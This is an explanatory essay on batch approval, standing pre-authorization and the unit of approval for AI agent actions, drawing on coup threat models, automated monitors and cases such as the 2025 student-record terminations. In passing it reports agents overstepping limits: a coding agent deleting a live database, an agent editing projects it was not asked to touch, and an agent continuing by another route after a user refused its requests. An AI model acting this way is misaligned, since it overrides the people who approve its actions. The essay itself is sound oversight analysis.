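# Batch approval and standing pre-authorization of AI actions

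## Why approval is required for AI actions, and why it becomes coarse

Approval rules for AI systems require one or more people to approve an action with serious consequences before the system carries it out. They matter most for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions with software tools, equipment or orders rather than only answering questions. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program or settling a set of accounts. The agent picks a first step, such as a command to run, and ordinary software runs the command and returns the result. The agent uses that result to pick the next step, and continues until it reaches the goal or someone stops it. One request can set off hundreds of actions, and the person who made it may see none of them.

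An approval rule puts a person into that loop. After the agent chooses a step, the software waits for this person, the approver, to say yes before executing it. For more serious actions, a rule may require several approvers, and the number required is called the quorum. A "two of five" quorum means that any two of five designated people can approve an action, even if the other three are absent or object.

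### Two keys and two signatures

Requiring approval for actions is a much older practice than AI. Its most familiar form is the two-person rule, under which nobody may carry out an especially critical operation alone. The US Air Force applies it to nuclear weapons to prevent one person from launching a missile by accident or out of malice. When a launch order reaches a Minuteman missile crew, the two operators compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, which is kept in a safe with two locks. Each operator can open only one of the locks. If both agree that the order is valid, they insert two launch keys into slots too far apart for one person to reach and turn them together. A crew in a second launch control center has to do the same, so a launch takes four launch keys.

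Banks and businesses use the same idea against theft and error. Two employees may each hold half the combination to a vault, or a company's bylaws may require two executives to sign a check. Payment software can hold a large wire transfer until a second authorized person confirms it. Cloud computing companies have since applied the idea to running computer systems. Amazon Web Services, for instance, lets a customer name a team of approvers and set how many of them must agree, within a time limit, before anyone can open a protected backup.

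When the Air Force requires two people for a task, both must know the task and be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other. A second person's presence is not enough, and neither are two signatures from people who can't recognize a wrong step.

Even in the strictest version of the practice, however, the two operators in a missile crew confirm only that the launch order is authentic. They do not judge whether the launch is wise, and no second person has to approve the US president's decision to give the order. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

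### Why government AI might need several approvers

A second signature is usually required to prevent accidents and fraud, but some people also want it to keep a small group from seizing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to govern and a broad workforce to run the economy. Many of these people are reluctant to follow illegal or unethical orders, which has historically been a check on power. Machines that follow one leader's instructions would remove that check.

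In the podcast *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a head of state today who wants to escape legal limits has to offer supporters a justification they can rally behind, which rules out the most brazen moves. In the United States, such a leader would also face soldiers who are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues. But if robots fully replaced those soldiers, Davidson says, it might be completely legal under current law to program them to obey only the commander in chief.

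Davidson argues that a plotter would not need the whole force, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by persuading them that the coup has already won. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated military would be enough if it secretly obeyed the plotter and the rest defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. An approval rule that covered most military systems but left out a few units would therefore offer much less protection than its coverage suggests.

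All of this concerns AI that can stand in for soldiers and officials, which Forethought said in 2025 would have to be much more advanced than the AI that then existed. Governments have already started using AI, however. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude models reportedly played a part in the US raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. It also describes two ways that relying on people limits a leader's power. People can refuse orders, as South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and a large bureaucracy slows a leader down because so many people have to act on each decision.

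An approval rule is an attempt to put back by design some of what automation takes away. The 2025 report has a table of candidate rules, and one of them holds that no single individual should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Forethought describes two ways to get there:

- Different weapons systems answer to different people. Junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, and a general can direct a large force only by going through those officers, much as generals do now.
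- A large group of weapons acts as one force, but its orders take effect only after several people approve them. Larger changes in strategic objectives could call for more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

The paper extends the second idea to AI research, where someone could train the next generation of models to secretly serve one person. Models could refuse to help with research that has both legitimate and dangerous uses until several named people approve it, and the projects that use the most computing power could require more approvals.

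These recommendations are outlines, presented as preliminary and with significant uncertainty about which rules would work best. The 2026 document includes "multi-party authorization schemes" in a short list of ideas for autonomous weapons, alongside technical guardrails, a cap on the force that any one human can command, and geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area. Forethought does not say how many approvers there should be, who should appoint them, or what information they should have when they decide. The last omission matters a great deal because an order to a large group of weapons is one item on a form but thousands of separate actions in the field, so "several people approved the order" could describe very different amounts of human judgment.

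Forethought warned in 2025 that overly cautious rules could lower productivity, and that such rules are harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. The 2026 policy ideas also concede that some rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition. An approval scheme that halts work is unlikely to last.

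### The arithmetic of volume

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that AI agents in a government department propose 10,000 actions a day, and that each action needs two approvers who each take one minute. Approval would then take 20,000 minutes a day, which is about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour working days.

Now suppose that the quorum is two of five. If the five approvers share the load evenly, each has almost 67 hours of work per day. If they instead spend a full eight hours each only on approvals, they have about seven seconds for each judgment. Requiring a third signature on every action would add another 167 hours of work a day, even though it looks safer. The same five people working eight hours would then have under five seconds for each judgment.

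Ten thousand actions a day is a small number for companies that build AI. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said that about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering on its main internal platform at any given moment in August 2026, as the Reuters journalist Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Those agents made more than a billion decisions during the month. If two approvers had each spent a minute on every decision, the reviews would have taken more than 33 million hours, a month's full-time work for roughly 200,000 people. Most of those decisions were presumably too minor to warrant a quorum, but someone or something has to pick out the ones that do.

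Anthropic published its figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which lists the company's ability to oversee and intervene in agents' actions as one of three things the public should be able to track. AI developers are an extreme case, but the use of agents is spreading well beyond them. Anthropic's economic research reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Anthropic's own coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. OpenAI's researchers now run coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. A person supervising several agents at once cannot watch every step each one takes.

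Working longer hours will not close a gap this large. Institutions can cope in three ways. They can approve actions in bundles, approve them in advance, or let a model review them. The first two make approval coarser, meaning that each approval covers more. Granularity is how much a single approval covers, and it ranges from one command to an entire military campaign.

### Four forms of approval

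The forms of approval are easiest to tell apart in an ordinary setting, such as the one between the owner of a small building firm and the bookkeeper who pays its bills.

In per-action approval, the approver accepts or rejects each action separately, when they can know its facts. For example, a bookkeeper brings the owner an invoice for a new roof. The owner knows the roofers finished on Tuesday and the price matches the quote, so she approves the payment.

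Batch approval is a single yes or no to a list of specific actions. For example, a bookkeeper prints a list of sixty payments and the owner signs at the bottom. Each payment is already specified on its own line, so the owner could question any of them, but her signature doesn't show whether she read all sixty lines or only the total.

A standing pre-authorization is permission given in advance for any action that meets stated conditions. For example, a firm's owner might tell the bookkeeper to pay any invoice under $500 from the firm's five regular suppliers until the end of the year. The permission's scope is the set of actions it covers. The owner sets the scope before the invoices exist, so she can judge the rule but not the individual payments. The bookkeeper decides whether each invoice fits.

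A blanket authorization is a standing pre-authorization with few or no conditions, limits or end date. An example is an owner who signs a book of blank checks and leaves it in the office while on vacation. No sharp line separates this from the previous case. A permission gets closer to a blanket authorization each time someone raises the limit, drops a condition, or postpones the end date.

Automated review is a different kind of change because it replaces the human approver with a model that allows, blocks or refers an agent's actions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that every agent action on Anthropic's internal platform passes through an online monitor before execution, usually within seconds. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 in the month. A separate system examines activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week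 for more automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases go to humans each week, while the agents make more than 200 million decisions. These are the company's own figures, and the blocking rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

An institution can combine these arrangements, for example by writing a standing permission and having an automated reviewer decide which actions meet its conditions. Such arrangements can be reasonable because seven seconds of attention per action is a weak safeguard, and users of coding agents approve the great majority of requests when asked about every step. Two officials who spend a morning arguing over the terms of a narrow permission may exercise more judgment than they would by clicking through 10,000 requests. Anyone who insists on approval for every action has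 to explain how reviewers will give each one enough attention.

Coarse approval also weakens the protection that approval is meant to provide. Forethought wanted several people to stand between a leader and a dangerous order, as soldiers and officials do today. A soldier who receives an unlawful order knows what it is, but an approver who signed a list or a standing rule in advance may learn of a particular action only after it has happened, or never. The log will still show the right number of valid signatures from the right people, but it is unclear what they consented to if they did not see the action.

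## What counts as one action

A rule that people must approve every action has no definite meaning until someone defines the unit of approval, which is the thing an approver says yes or no to. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to reorganize a website's login code. That one request may lead to a six-step plan and dozens of commands that read files, change files and run tests. "Approve every action" could therefore mean one decision, six decisions or several dozen for the same work.

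The approval workload also depends on what counts as one action. If the government department with 10,000 proposed actions a day counted every ten as one, its daily approvals would take about 33 hours instead of 333. An institution could reduce its workload just by redefining "action" and still claim that people approve every one.

### Units in current products

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed public documentation for 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of them ask a person before at least some actions, and 14 let someone write rules for the agent in advance. The products, many of them coding agents, define a single action quite differently.

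| Unit | What one yes covers | Products that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Single command | One instruction to the computer | Claude Code, Manus, Cursor, Windsurf, Copilot CLI |
| Tool call | One use of a named function, such as sending an email | ChatGPT Actions, LangChain |
| Plan | An outline of the steps, before work starts | Devin |
| Session | All actions of some kind until the session ends | Copilot CLI, Claude Code's "always allow" |
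| Rule | Any action that matches a written condition | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

OpenAI's Codex lets the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, and asks for the user's approval only when the agent needs to go outside it.

The unit also affects what the approver sees. Devin shows a written plan, and Claude Code shows proposed file edits line by line, but most everyday prompts show a single raw command. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT's default prompt for outside services gives no context.

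Session permissions and rules also tend to grow. Each click on "always allow" adds to the actions the agent can take without approval, and few products help users remove any. Wang and colleagues link this growth to an incident in July 2025, when the coding agent of the software company Replit deleted a live database. They attribute the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. But they also use the incident as an example of permissions that start out too broad, so it is weak evidence of gradual growth.

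### Consent to an act and consent to a kind of act

Philosophers distinguish a particular act from a kind of act, and people can consent to either. A host who says "have the last slice of pie" consents to one act, while a host who says "help yourself to anything in the fridge" consents to a kind of act, which includes drinking milk the host never thought about. As worded, the permission also covers the cake for tomorrow's birthday party, although the host would have refused if asked.

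Writing a rule approves a kind of action, whereas approving a command covers only one act. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects as well. The agent overreached by doing more than it was asked, though it stayed within its permission.

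Medical researchers have debated the same distinction since the 1990s because of biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data for reuse. Under the older norm of specific consent, participants agree to each study separately. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, explain why this norm became hard to keep. New projects may use stored samples hundreds of times a year, storage can last for decades, and people donate before anyone has planned most of the research. Most biobanks now use some version of broad consent, in which donors agree once to research within a stated scope and an ethics committee usually checks each new use.

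Critics object that donors cannot give informed consent to studies nobody has thought of yet. *Ethics and biobanks* replies that consent is informed if the information covers everything relevant to the donor's choice, and that general information may be enough when many studies carry the same risks. Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that biobanks largely fit this description. Once the sample is in storage, the donor faces almost no physical risk. The main danger is a leak of personal information, which depends on how well the biobank is run and very little on which study uses the sample. For this reason, *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes broad consent as consent to governance.

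This defense works less well when studies differ in ways that matter to the donor. Good data security does not address a donor's objection to military research. Mikkelsen and colleagues accept that broad consent does less to protect donors' values, and they would combine it with strong ethical review and continuing contact with donors. Under another proposal, meta-consent, each donor chooses how much a single consent covers. A donor might ask to decide on each study with military uses but give one broad consent to publicly funded health research. Mikkelsen and colleagues doubt that this would work well, because research rarely fits such neat categories.

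A donor's circumstances can also change after they consent. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open-Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, describe a healthy 25-year-old who lets researchers see all current and future health records. Years later, those records may mention mental illness or addiction, and the patient might now refuse, but usually nobody asks again. They propose limiting access to future records to a set period, such as five years. They add that European law does not accept blanket consent, meaning consent to unspecified future research of every kind.

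A person who consents to a single act can consider anything known about it, such as its cost, target and date, but that consent cannot cover acts nobody has proposed yet. Consent to a kind of act can cover those, but the person giving it has judged only the features that all such acts share. A donor accepts a risk to herself, while an official who approves an AI system's actions usually accepts risks on behalf of other people, which is a reason to be stricter.

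### A working criterion

The biobank debate suggests a test for choosing the unit of approval. A unit is small enough if the approver could see any reason to refuse when deciding, and if refusing the whole unit would be a sensible response to that reason.

If line 40 of the building firm's list of sixty payments is a forged invoice, the owner has a reason to refuse that payment but not the other 59. With a single yes or no, she must either hold up all sixty or pay the forger. Deciding on each payment separately would fix the problem. Approving each dollar separately would achieve nothing more, because nobody has a reason to refuse the 300th dollar of a genuine bill.

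The reason must be one that a competent approver with the relevant facts would have. Otherwise, any unit would count as one action if the approver knew too little to object.

### Four hard cases

A short command can delete a folder and everything in it, and approving it takes the same click as approving a command that lists the folder's files. The reason to refuse is what would be lost. If the whole folder matters, one decision is enough, provided the prompt shows what will be deleted. If nine files are junk and the tenth is the only copy of a contract, the approver needs to decide on the files separately. Software cannot easily tell which deletions are safe by checking commands against a list of forbidden ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all temporary files in a project, which is safe or unsafe depending on how that project uses them. Salerno and colleagues recommend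 that prompts show whether an action can be undone, because the practitioners they studied cared about this as well as the type of action.

An agent tidying up the accounts on a government network could make 500 harmless-looking changes over a month that together give one official control of the network. It might add a backup administrator, send security alerts to a new mailbox, and remove some unused accounts. If each change needs approval from two of five people who share the work evenly, each approver sees about 200 changes, and any given pair has approved only about 50 together. Showing all 500 changes to all five approvers, one at a time, might not help, because no single change is worth refusing.

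Here the unit is too small. The approvers' reason to refuse is that one person ends up in control, so they need to decide on that outcome. The criterion therefore has to rule out units that are too small for the approvers' reasons as well as units that are too large. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, likewise warn that approval gates can miss actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous." They propose limiting the possible damage with layers of restrictions on the agent. An institution could also use two units at once, approving individual changes to catch ordinary mistakes and making a separate decision whenever the group of people who can control the network would change.

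The later steps of a plan may depend on facts that nobody knows when the approvers see it. Suppose a benefits system pays some people twice, and an agent plans to collect records, compare them, identify the cause and fix it. The fix might change one line of code, or it might take money back from 4,000 households. The approvers can judge the collection of records as a particular act, but they can approve the fix only as a kind of act.

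Wang and colleagues argue that users cannot specify every permission in advance because new goals come up along the way and agents have to revise their plans. It therefore makes sense for approval of a plan to stop at the first serious step whose content is still unknown, and for the approvers to decide again once they know it. Devin similarly asks users to review its plan and later the finished code. That works for code that stays in draft until someone accepts it. But when a step takes money from households, the approvers have to make the second decision before the step.

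An official approves an order to suspend payments to 1,000 people whom a model has flagged for fraud. Some reasons to refuse apply to everyone on the list. The suspensions might be unlawful or the model might be unreliable, and one decision could deal with either problem. Other reasons apply to a single person, such as a woman who has already repaid the money or a man who shares his name with a suspect. Acting on those reasons requires looking at individuals, so the order needs one decision about its legality and 1,000 about the facts. If the order only sent the same reminder letter to 1,000 people, one decision would probably be enough. Military lawyers face a version of this problem when they ask what counts as "an attack".

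### Splitting

In all four cases it matters who chooses the unit, because a person asking for approval could make it small enough to avoid scrutiny. The problem is familiar in US government purchasing, where agencies can buy cheaper items through simpler procedures. The lowest limit, the micro-purchase threshold, rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Inflation Adjustment of Acquisition Related Thresholds* (2025).

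Splitting means dividing one large action into smaller ones that each fall below the level needing approval. For example, if an office needs 40 laptops at $1,000 each, a single order would cost $40,000 and exceed the limit, but three orders of $13,000, $13,000 and $14,000 would each fall below it. The office would get the same laptops and avoid the stricter procedure.

*Part 13* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, prohibits this. It applies the limit to the total requirement, which is 40 laptops however many orders the office writes. Changing the number of orders is easier than hiding how many laptops the office needs. Regulators have since rewritten the text, and released it on September 18, 2025, according to the law firm Schwabe's *Revisions to FAR Simplified Acquisition Rules*. The new version, published as *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the ban for the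 higher limit on simplified purchasing. Formal rule-making is still to come.

Both versions prohibit dividing a requirement "merely" to qualify for the easier procedure. A buyer who has another reason to order in stages is not breaking the rule, so enforcing it requires judging motive, which is difficult with people and harder with AI agents. An agent might break up a task because small requests tend to succeed, without intending to evade review.

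Agents also write their own commands, which gives them a lot of control over what counts as one action. An agent can split a large transfer into many small ones, or join ten operations into a single line that a hurried approver reads only halfway. A refusal raises the same problem, because the agent may look for another way to do what the approver thought they had stopped. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether the new approach respected his limits. Salerno and colleagues note that agents normally look for alternatives, and that doing so does not prove this one bypassed a restriction. They want products to let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

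A safer design would define one action by its effects, such as how much money moves, how many people lose a payment or who gains control. Someone other than the requester should measure those effects. Caps on totals are one way to enforce the limit on what one action can include.

### Objections to the criterion

One objection is that work does not come in natural units. *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* makes this point about research, which often forms a continuum with no obvious place where new consent becomes necessary. The article concludes that a biobank needs an independent ethics board whatever form of consent it uses. AI agents probably present a similar problem, in that someone will have to judge borderline cases however an action is defined. The criterion can still help, because approvers can check for a new reason to refuse without agreeing on exactly where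 one action ends and the next begins.

Approvers may also disagree about what counts as a reason to object. A lawyer might object to one clause in an order, while an engineer objects to one command. If the unit of approval has to be fine enough for everyone, there could be too many decisions to manage. Huang and Zhou warn that classifying actions too finely creates a maintenance burden, while classifying them too coarsely blocks safe ones. Mikkelsen and colleagues worry that repeated requests for consent will tire people out or become routine. An institution could give the lawyer and the engineer different units, but then two signatures would no longer mean that two people had judged the same thing.

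The hardest objection is that many effects show up only in the aggregate. Suppose agents at thirty agencies each postpone one safety inspection to save money. Each delay is defensible, but together they leave a region without inspections. No agency asked for that result, so no approver had the chance to refuse it. The criterion implies that someone should have reviewed the delays together, but it does not help anyone work out in advance which delays belong together. The 500 account changes are easier to handle, because an institution can know beforehand to watch who controls its network. Approval can protect against combined effects that people define in advance, but finding the others requires monitoring what the agents have done.

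## Batch approval: one decision on many actions

Batch approval, a single yes or no to a list of specific actions, weakens approval in two ways. The approver has less time for each action, so a bad one may go unnoticed. An approver who does notice it may be unable to refuse it without refusing everything else. A screen that lists 200 actions above one "approve all" button creates both problems. Giving each action its own checkbox solves the second, but the approver still has 200 actions to read.

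### The price of a package

Suppose an AI agent proposes five actions as one list, and the approver reads all five carefully. She values them, in arbitrary units, at +4, +3, +3, +2 and −9. The whole list is worth +3 to her and refusing it is worth 0, so she approves it. If she could decide on each action separately, she would approve the first four and refuse the fifth, for a total of +12. She knows when she approves the list that bundling the actions leaves her 9 units worse off.

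More approvers would not help. If a rule requires five signatures and all five people value the actions as she does, each of them compares +3 for approving the batch with 0 for rejecting it, and signs. The log then shows unanimous approval of an action that all five would have refused on its own.

This gives power to whoever composes the list. The four good actions are worth 12 together, so the list is still worth approving with any fifth action that does less than 12 units of harm. A longer list of good actions leaves room for more harm. If the building firm's owner values each of 59 genuine payments at +1, she is better off approving them along with a forged invoice that costs her 58 than rejecting the whole list, even if she spots the forgery.

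A real owner would cross out the forged line and sign the rest. The forced choice arises only when the approver can't change the list, or when changing it would lose too much value. Suppose sending the five actions back would delay the four useful ones, for a loss of 5. The approver would then compare the value of approving the list with −5, and would accept a fifth action as bad as −16.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who can make voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose a voter wants a school budget of $100 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the proposal would leave the schools with $40 million, she will accept any budget up to $160 million. If the fallback is $80 million, she will accept only up to $120 million. A worse fallback gives the person making the proposal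 more power, so an urgent list deserves more suspicion than a routine one.

Legislatures do the same with omnibus bills, which combine many measures in a single vote. Glen Krutz's book *Hitching a Ride* (2001) describes how leaders in the US Congress add measures that might fail alone to bills that members feel they have to pass. In December 2020, Congress passed a 5,593-page spending and pandemic relief bill within hours of releasing the final text. Members had no time to read it, and they couldn't vote against a provision they disliked without also voting against the relief.

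Packages can also help people compromise. In the example below, three approvers must all agree, and each of three actions greatly benefits one of them and slightly harms the other two.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver 1 | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Approver 2 | −2 | +5 | −2 | +1 |
| Approver 3 | −2 | −2 | +5 | +1 |

Voting on the actions separately would block all three, although everyone is better off with the whole list. Budgets agreed between departments often work this way. Each of the three actions has a supporter among the approvers, unlike the −9 action in the five-item list, which someone outside the quorum had added and no approver wanted.

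### Student records in spring 2025

In spring 2025, the US government made a batch decision about foreign students, using a list from an ordinary database search. No AI agent was involved. The best account is in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025), from the case of Akshar Patel, an information systems student in Texas.

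Andre Watson, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, testified that his department had run just under 1.3 million names from SEVIS, its system for tracking foreign students, through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database. That database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged. Between 10 and 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, spent two to three weeks on the search. It produced more than 16,000 hits, and just over 6,400 remained after staff checked that the records in both databases belonged to the same person.

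DHS sent the names to the State Department in daily spreadsheets. At 4:58 p.m. on April 1, Watson sent one listing 735 students, including Patel. The State Department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day, having sorted the students into two groups. It asked how DHS wanted to prioritize revoking the visas of students who still had valid ones, and it asked DHS to terminate the SEVIS records of students without valid visas. Fifteen minutes later, a DHS division chief wrote back, "Please terminate all in SEVIS," according to Associated Press reporter Balingit (2025).

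Fifteen minutes for 735 students is about 1.2 seconds each. The official may have seen some of the names earlier, since the list came from DHS. But the State Department had asked for terminations in only one of the two groups, and the reply covered both. The official could have dealt with the groups separately or taken out individual names but did neither, so this was a failure of attention.

Anyone who looked at Patel's entry would have found a reason to hesitate. Police had stopped him for speeding in 2018 and charged him with reckless driving, and the record included the words "case dismissed." According to Judge Ana Reyes, Patel had also told government agencies about the ticket at least twice, and they had let him keep his status.

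Watson told the court that his staff had carried out a "case-by-case review," sorting the hits by charge and outcome and scrutinizing each record "based on the criminal history." Reyes was not persuaded that anyone had asked whether Patel in particular should stay in the country. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, says it remains unclear whether individual review at either department spared anyone.

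Judge Jeffrey White, who heard related cases in California, reached a firmer conclusion from Watson's testimony. Reason's *Trump's Mass Cancellation of Student Visas* quotes his finding that the only individualized assessment was whether the person in the crime database was also the person in SEVIS. On that finding, staff checked every student's identity but never considered whether a dismissed speeding charge was a good reason to end someone's record. The government later found that 23 of the identity matches were false.

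White ruled in May 2025 that the terminations were probably arbitrary and capricious, the legal standard for setting aside an agency's decision. In his order, he attributed the fifteen-minute decision to the State Department, but the emails discussed at Patel's hearing show that DHS made it. Reyes never ruled. She said everyone could agree that the process was arbitrary and capricious, but she was trying to help one student without blocking a whole policy, and she told the government's lawyer that he did not want her to rule.

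The government also argued that ending a SEVIS record was only an "investigative red flag" and left the student's legal status intact. Most courts rejected this argument. White pointed out that DHS told the public that students whose records end for failing to maintain status lose permission to work. The government's lawyer in Patel's case conceded that "failure to maintain status" was not necessarily the right label for him.

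It took much longer to undo the decision than to make it. By the end of April, about 60 lawsuits were under way, according to Patel's lawyer. ICE, the immigration agency within DHS that runs SEVIS, had by then begun restoring the records, about 4,700 in total according to Reason. In the US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the judge wrote that the government had still given him no justification for ending four students' records. One of them, Stephen Azu, had three traffic violations, including a parking ticket. The judge protected all four despite the restoration, because he did not trust ICE's new policy to prevent another unlawful termination.

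White's injunction covered affected students nationwide. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting, in Part, and Denying, in Part Motions to Stay* (2025), he kept that scope but allowed arrests based on new information unrelated to the terminations. The court's *Order Modifying Preliminary Injunctions Following Limited Remand* (2025) added this change to the injunction that November. The case was still open in January 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Doe v. Trump*.

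Some of the damage lasted after ICE restored the records. Bates, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Motion for Amended Preliminary Injunction*, on behalf of several students, that the students' visas were still revoked, so they could not leave the country and return without new ones. One of the students, Jing Tao, had called the police because her boyfriend frightened her. Officers took her into custody as a precaution, and she was never charged. This is her lawyers' account, but it shows the kind of explanation a reviewer would have heard by asking her.

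### Denials signed fifty at a time

A private company's use of batches raises a harder question, because there the reason for refusing each item may apply to all of them. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system that the US health insurer Cigna calls PxDx. The system checks whether the treatment on a claim is on Cigna's list of accepted treatments for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the system sends the claim to a company doctor to deny.

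ProPublica found that doctors signed these denials in batches, without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters, adding that fifty took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied some 60,000 claims in a single month.

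Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology that matched codes without any artificial intelligence and helped the company pay routine claims faster. The review takes place after treatment, so Cigna said it does not deny anyone care. But the patient may still have to pay the bill, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal.

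A mismatch between codes does not always justify refusing payment. A clinic may have entered the wrong code, or the patient may have needed an unusual test. If every mismatch did justify refusal, one decision on the matching rule would be enough, and the signatures would add little. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose vitamin D test cost $350, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay, and an outside reviewer eventually found the test medically necessary. Cigna's defense is strongest for cheap, routine tests with clear coding rules, and weakest where payment depends on whether the test was medically necessary for the individual patient.

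Patients in California sued Cigna in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. State lawmakers have also responded. A California law in effect since January 2025 allows only doctors and other qualified professionals to issue denials based on medical necessity, and it requires AI tools used in these reviews to consider the patient's own circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually before the insurer issues it. For PxDx, Arizona's requirement matters more than California's limit on who can issue denials, because doctors already signed Cigna's denials.

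### When the class is the judgment

Sometimes reviewing every item would add nothing to the decision. On January 21, 1977, President Jimmy Carter pardoned people who had violated the draft law between August 1964 and March 1973, during the Vietnam War. He did not examine individual cases, and the pardon covered people the government had never identified. Since nobody had drawn up a list, it was, strictly speaking, a decision about a closed class of past acts.

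His predecessor, Gerald Ford, had tried a more individual approach. In 1974 Ford offered clemency to draft offenders and deserters who applied, usually in return for public service, and a board examined many of the cases. Most eligible people never applied.

Carter had promised the pardon during his campaign as a way to heal the divisions of the war. That reason applied whether a man had acted from conscience or fear, so reading thousands of files would have given Carter no new grounds for refusal. He also excluded the cases in which individual facts mattered more. The pardon did not cover offenses involving force or violence, Selective Service officials who broke the law in their work, or soldiers who had deserted.

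Many veterans thought the pardon insulted those who had served, and others thought it unfair to forgive men who avoided the draft while leaving out deserters, who were often poorer. But these objections were about whom Carter chose to pardon, and he could weigh them all in a single decision. Similarly, ICE could restore all the student records at once because it had ended them all through the same faulty process. It didn't have to decide whether some of the students might deserve to lose their status under a proper review.

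An official who has an AI agent withdraw every letter sent with the wrong deadline can judge the error once, as long as that error is the only reason any letter is on the list to be withdrawn.

### Rules for taking a list apart

Assemblies have developed several protections against having to vote on packages. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, which many American associations follow, an assembly can vote to divide a motion and consider its parts separately if each could stand alone. When the parts concern unrelated subjects, a single member can demand a separate vote on any of them.

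City councils use consent calendars to save time on routine business. The council approves minutes, small contracts and similar items in one vote without discussion, but any member can pull an item off the list for a separate decision. In the five-action example, one approver with this right could remove the −9 action, and the other four would still pass.

This right works only if someone notices the bad item. It would not have helped Patel, because nobody was reading his entry, and a Cigna doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds has no reason to pull one. A council can partly make up for this by publishing its agenda in advance, so that residents and reporters can also look for problems. A reviewer who had no part in writing the list could give similar help to approvers of AI actions, if there is time between the listing and the approval.

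Single-subject rules restrict what can go on a list. More than forty US state constitutions require a bill to deal with only one subject. The stated aim in New Jersey's 1844 constitution was to avoid the "improper influences" that come from mixing unrelated matters in one law. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Michael Gilbert, 2006) distinguishes two practices that these rules are meant to stop. In logrolling, legislators trade votes so that a majority gains from the package, as in the table of three approvers. With a rider, someone who controls the contents of a popular bill adds a provision that most legislators oppose. Gilbert argues that courts should strike down riders and tolerate logrolling.

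A single subject is hard to define, since "public spending" could cover almost anything. Single-subject rules can stop someone from adding a new network administrator to a list of software updates, but they would do little to help an approver find a bad item in a list of similar actions. A forged invoice among sixty payments has the same subject as the other 59, and Patel's record had the same subject as the other student records on its list.

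Another protection is to let the final approver reject part of a package. Most US governors can veto individual items in a spending bill. Congress gave the president a similar power in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998 because the Constitution only lets a president sign or return a whole bill. Presidents therefore face the same all-or-nothing choice as the approver with five actions.

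### Group confirmations in the US Senate

In 2025 the US Senate removed a protection of this kind. Senators had long confirmed uncontroversial presidential nominees in groups, but only by unanimous consent, so a single objection could force a separate vote on a nominee. That year, Democrats withheld their consent from nearly all of President Trump's nominees, so each one needed separate procedural votes and up to two hours of debate.

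That September, the Republican majority set a precedent that allows a simple majority to take up a group of nominees below cabinet level, excluding judges. The Senate confirmed 48 nominees in one vote on September 18, by 51 to 47, and another 107 in October by the same margin.

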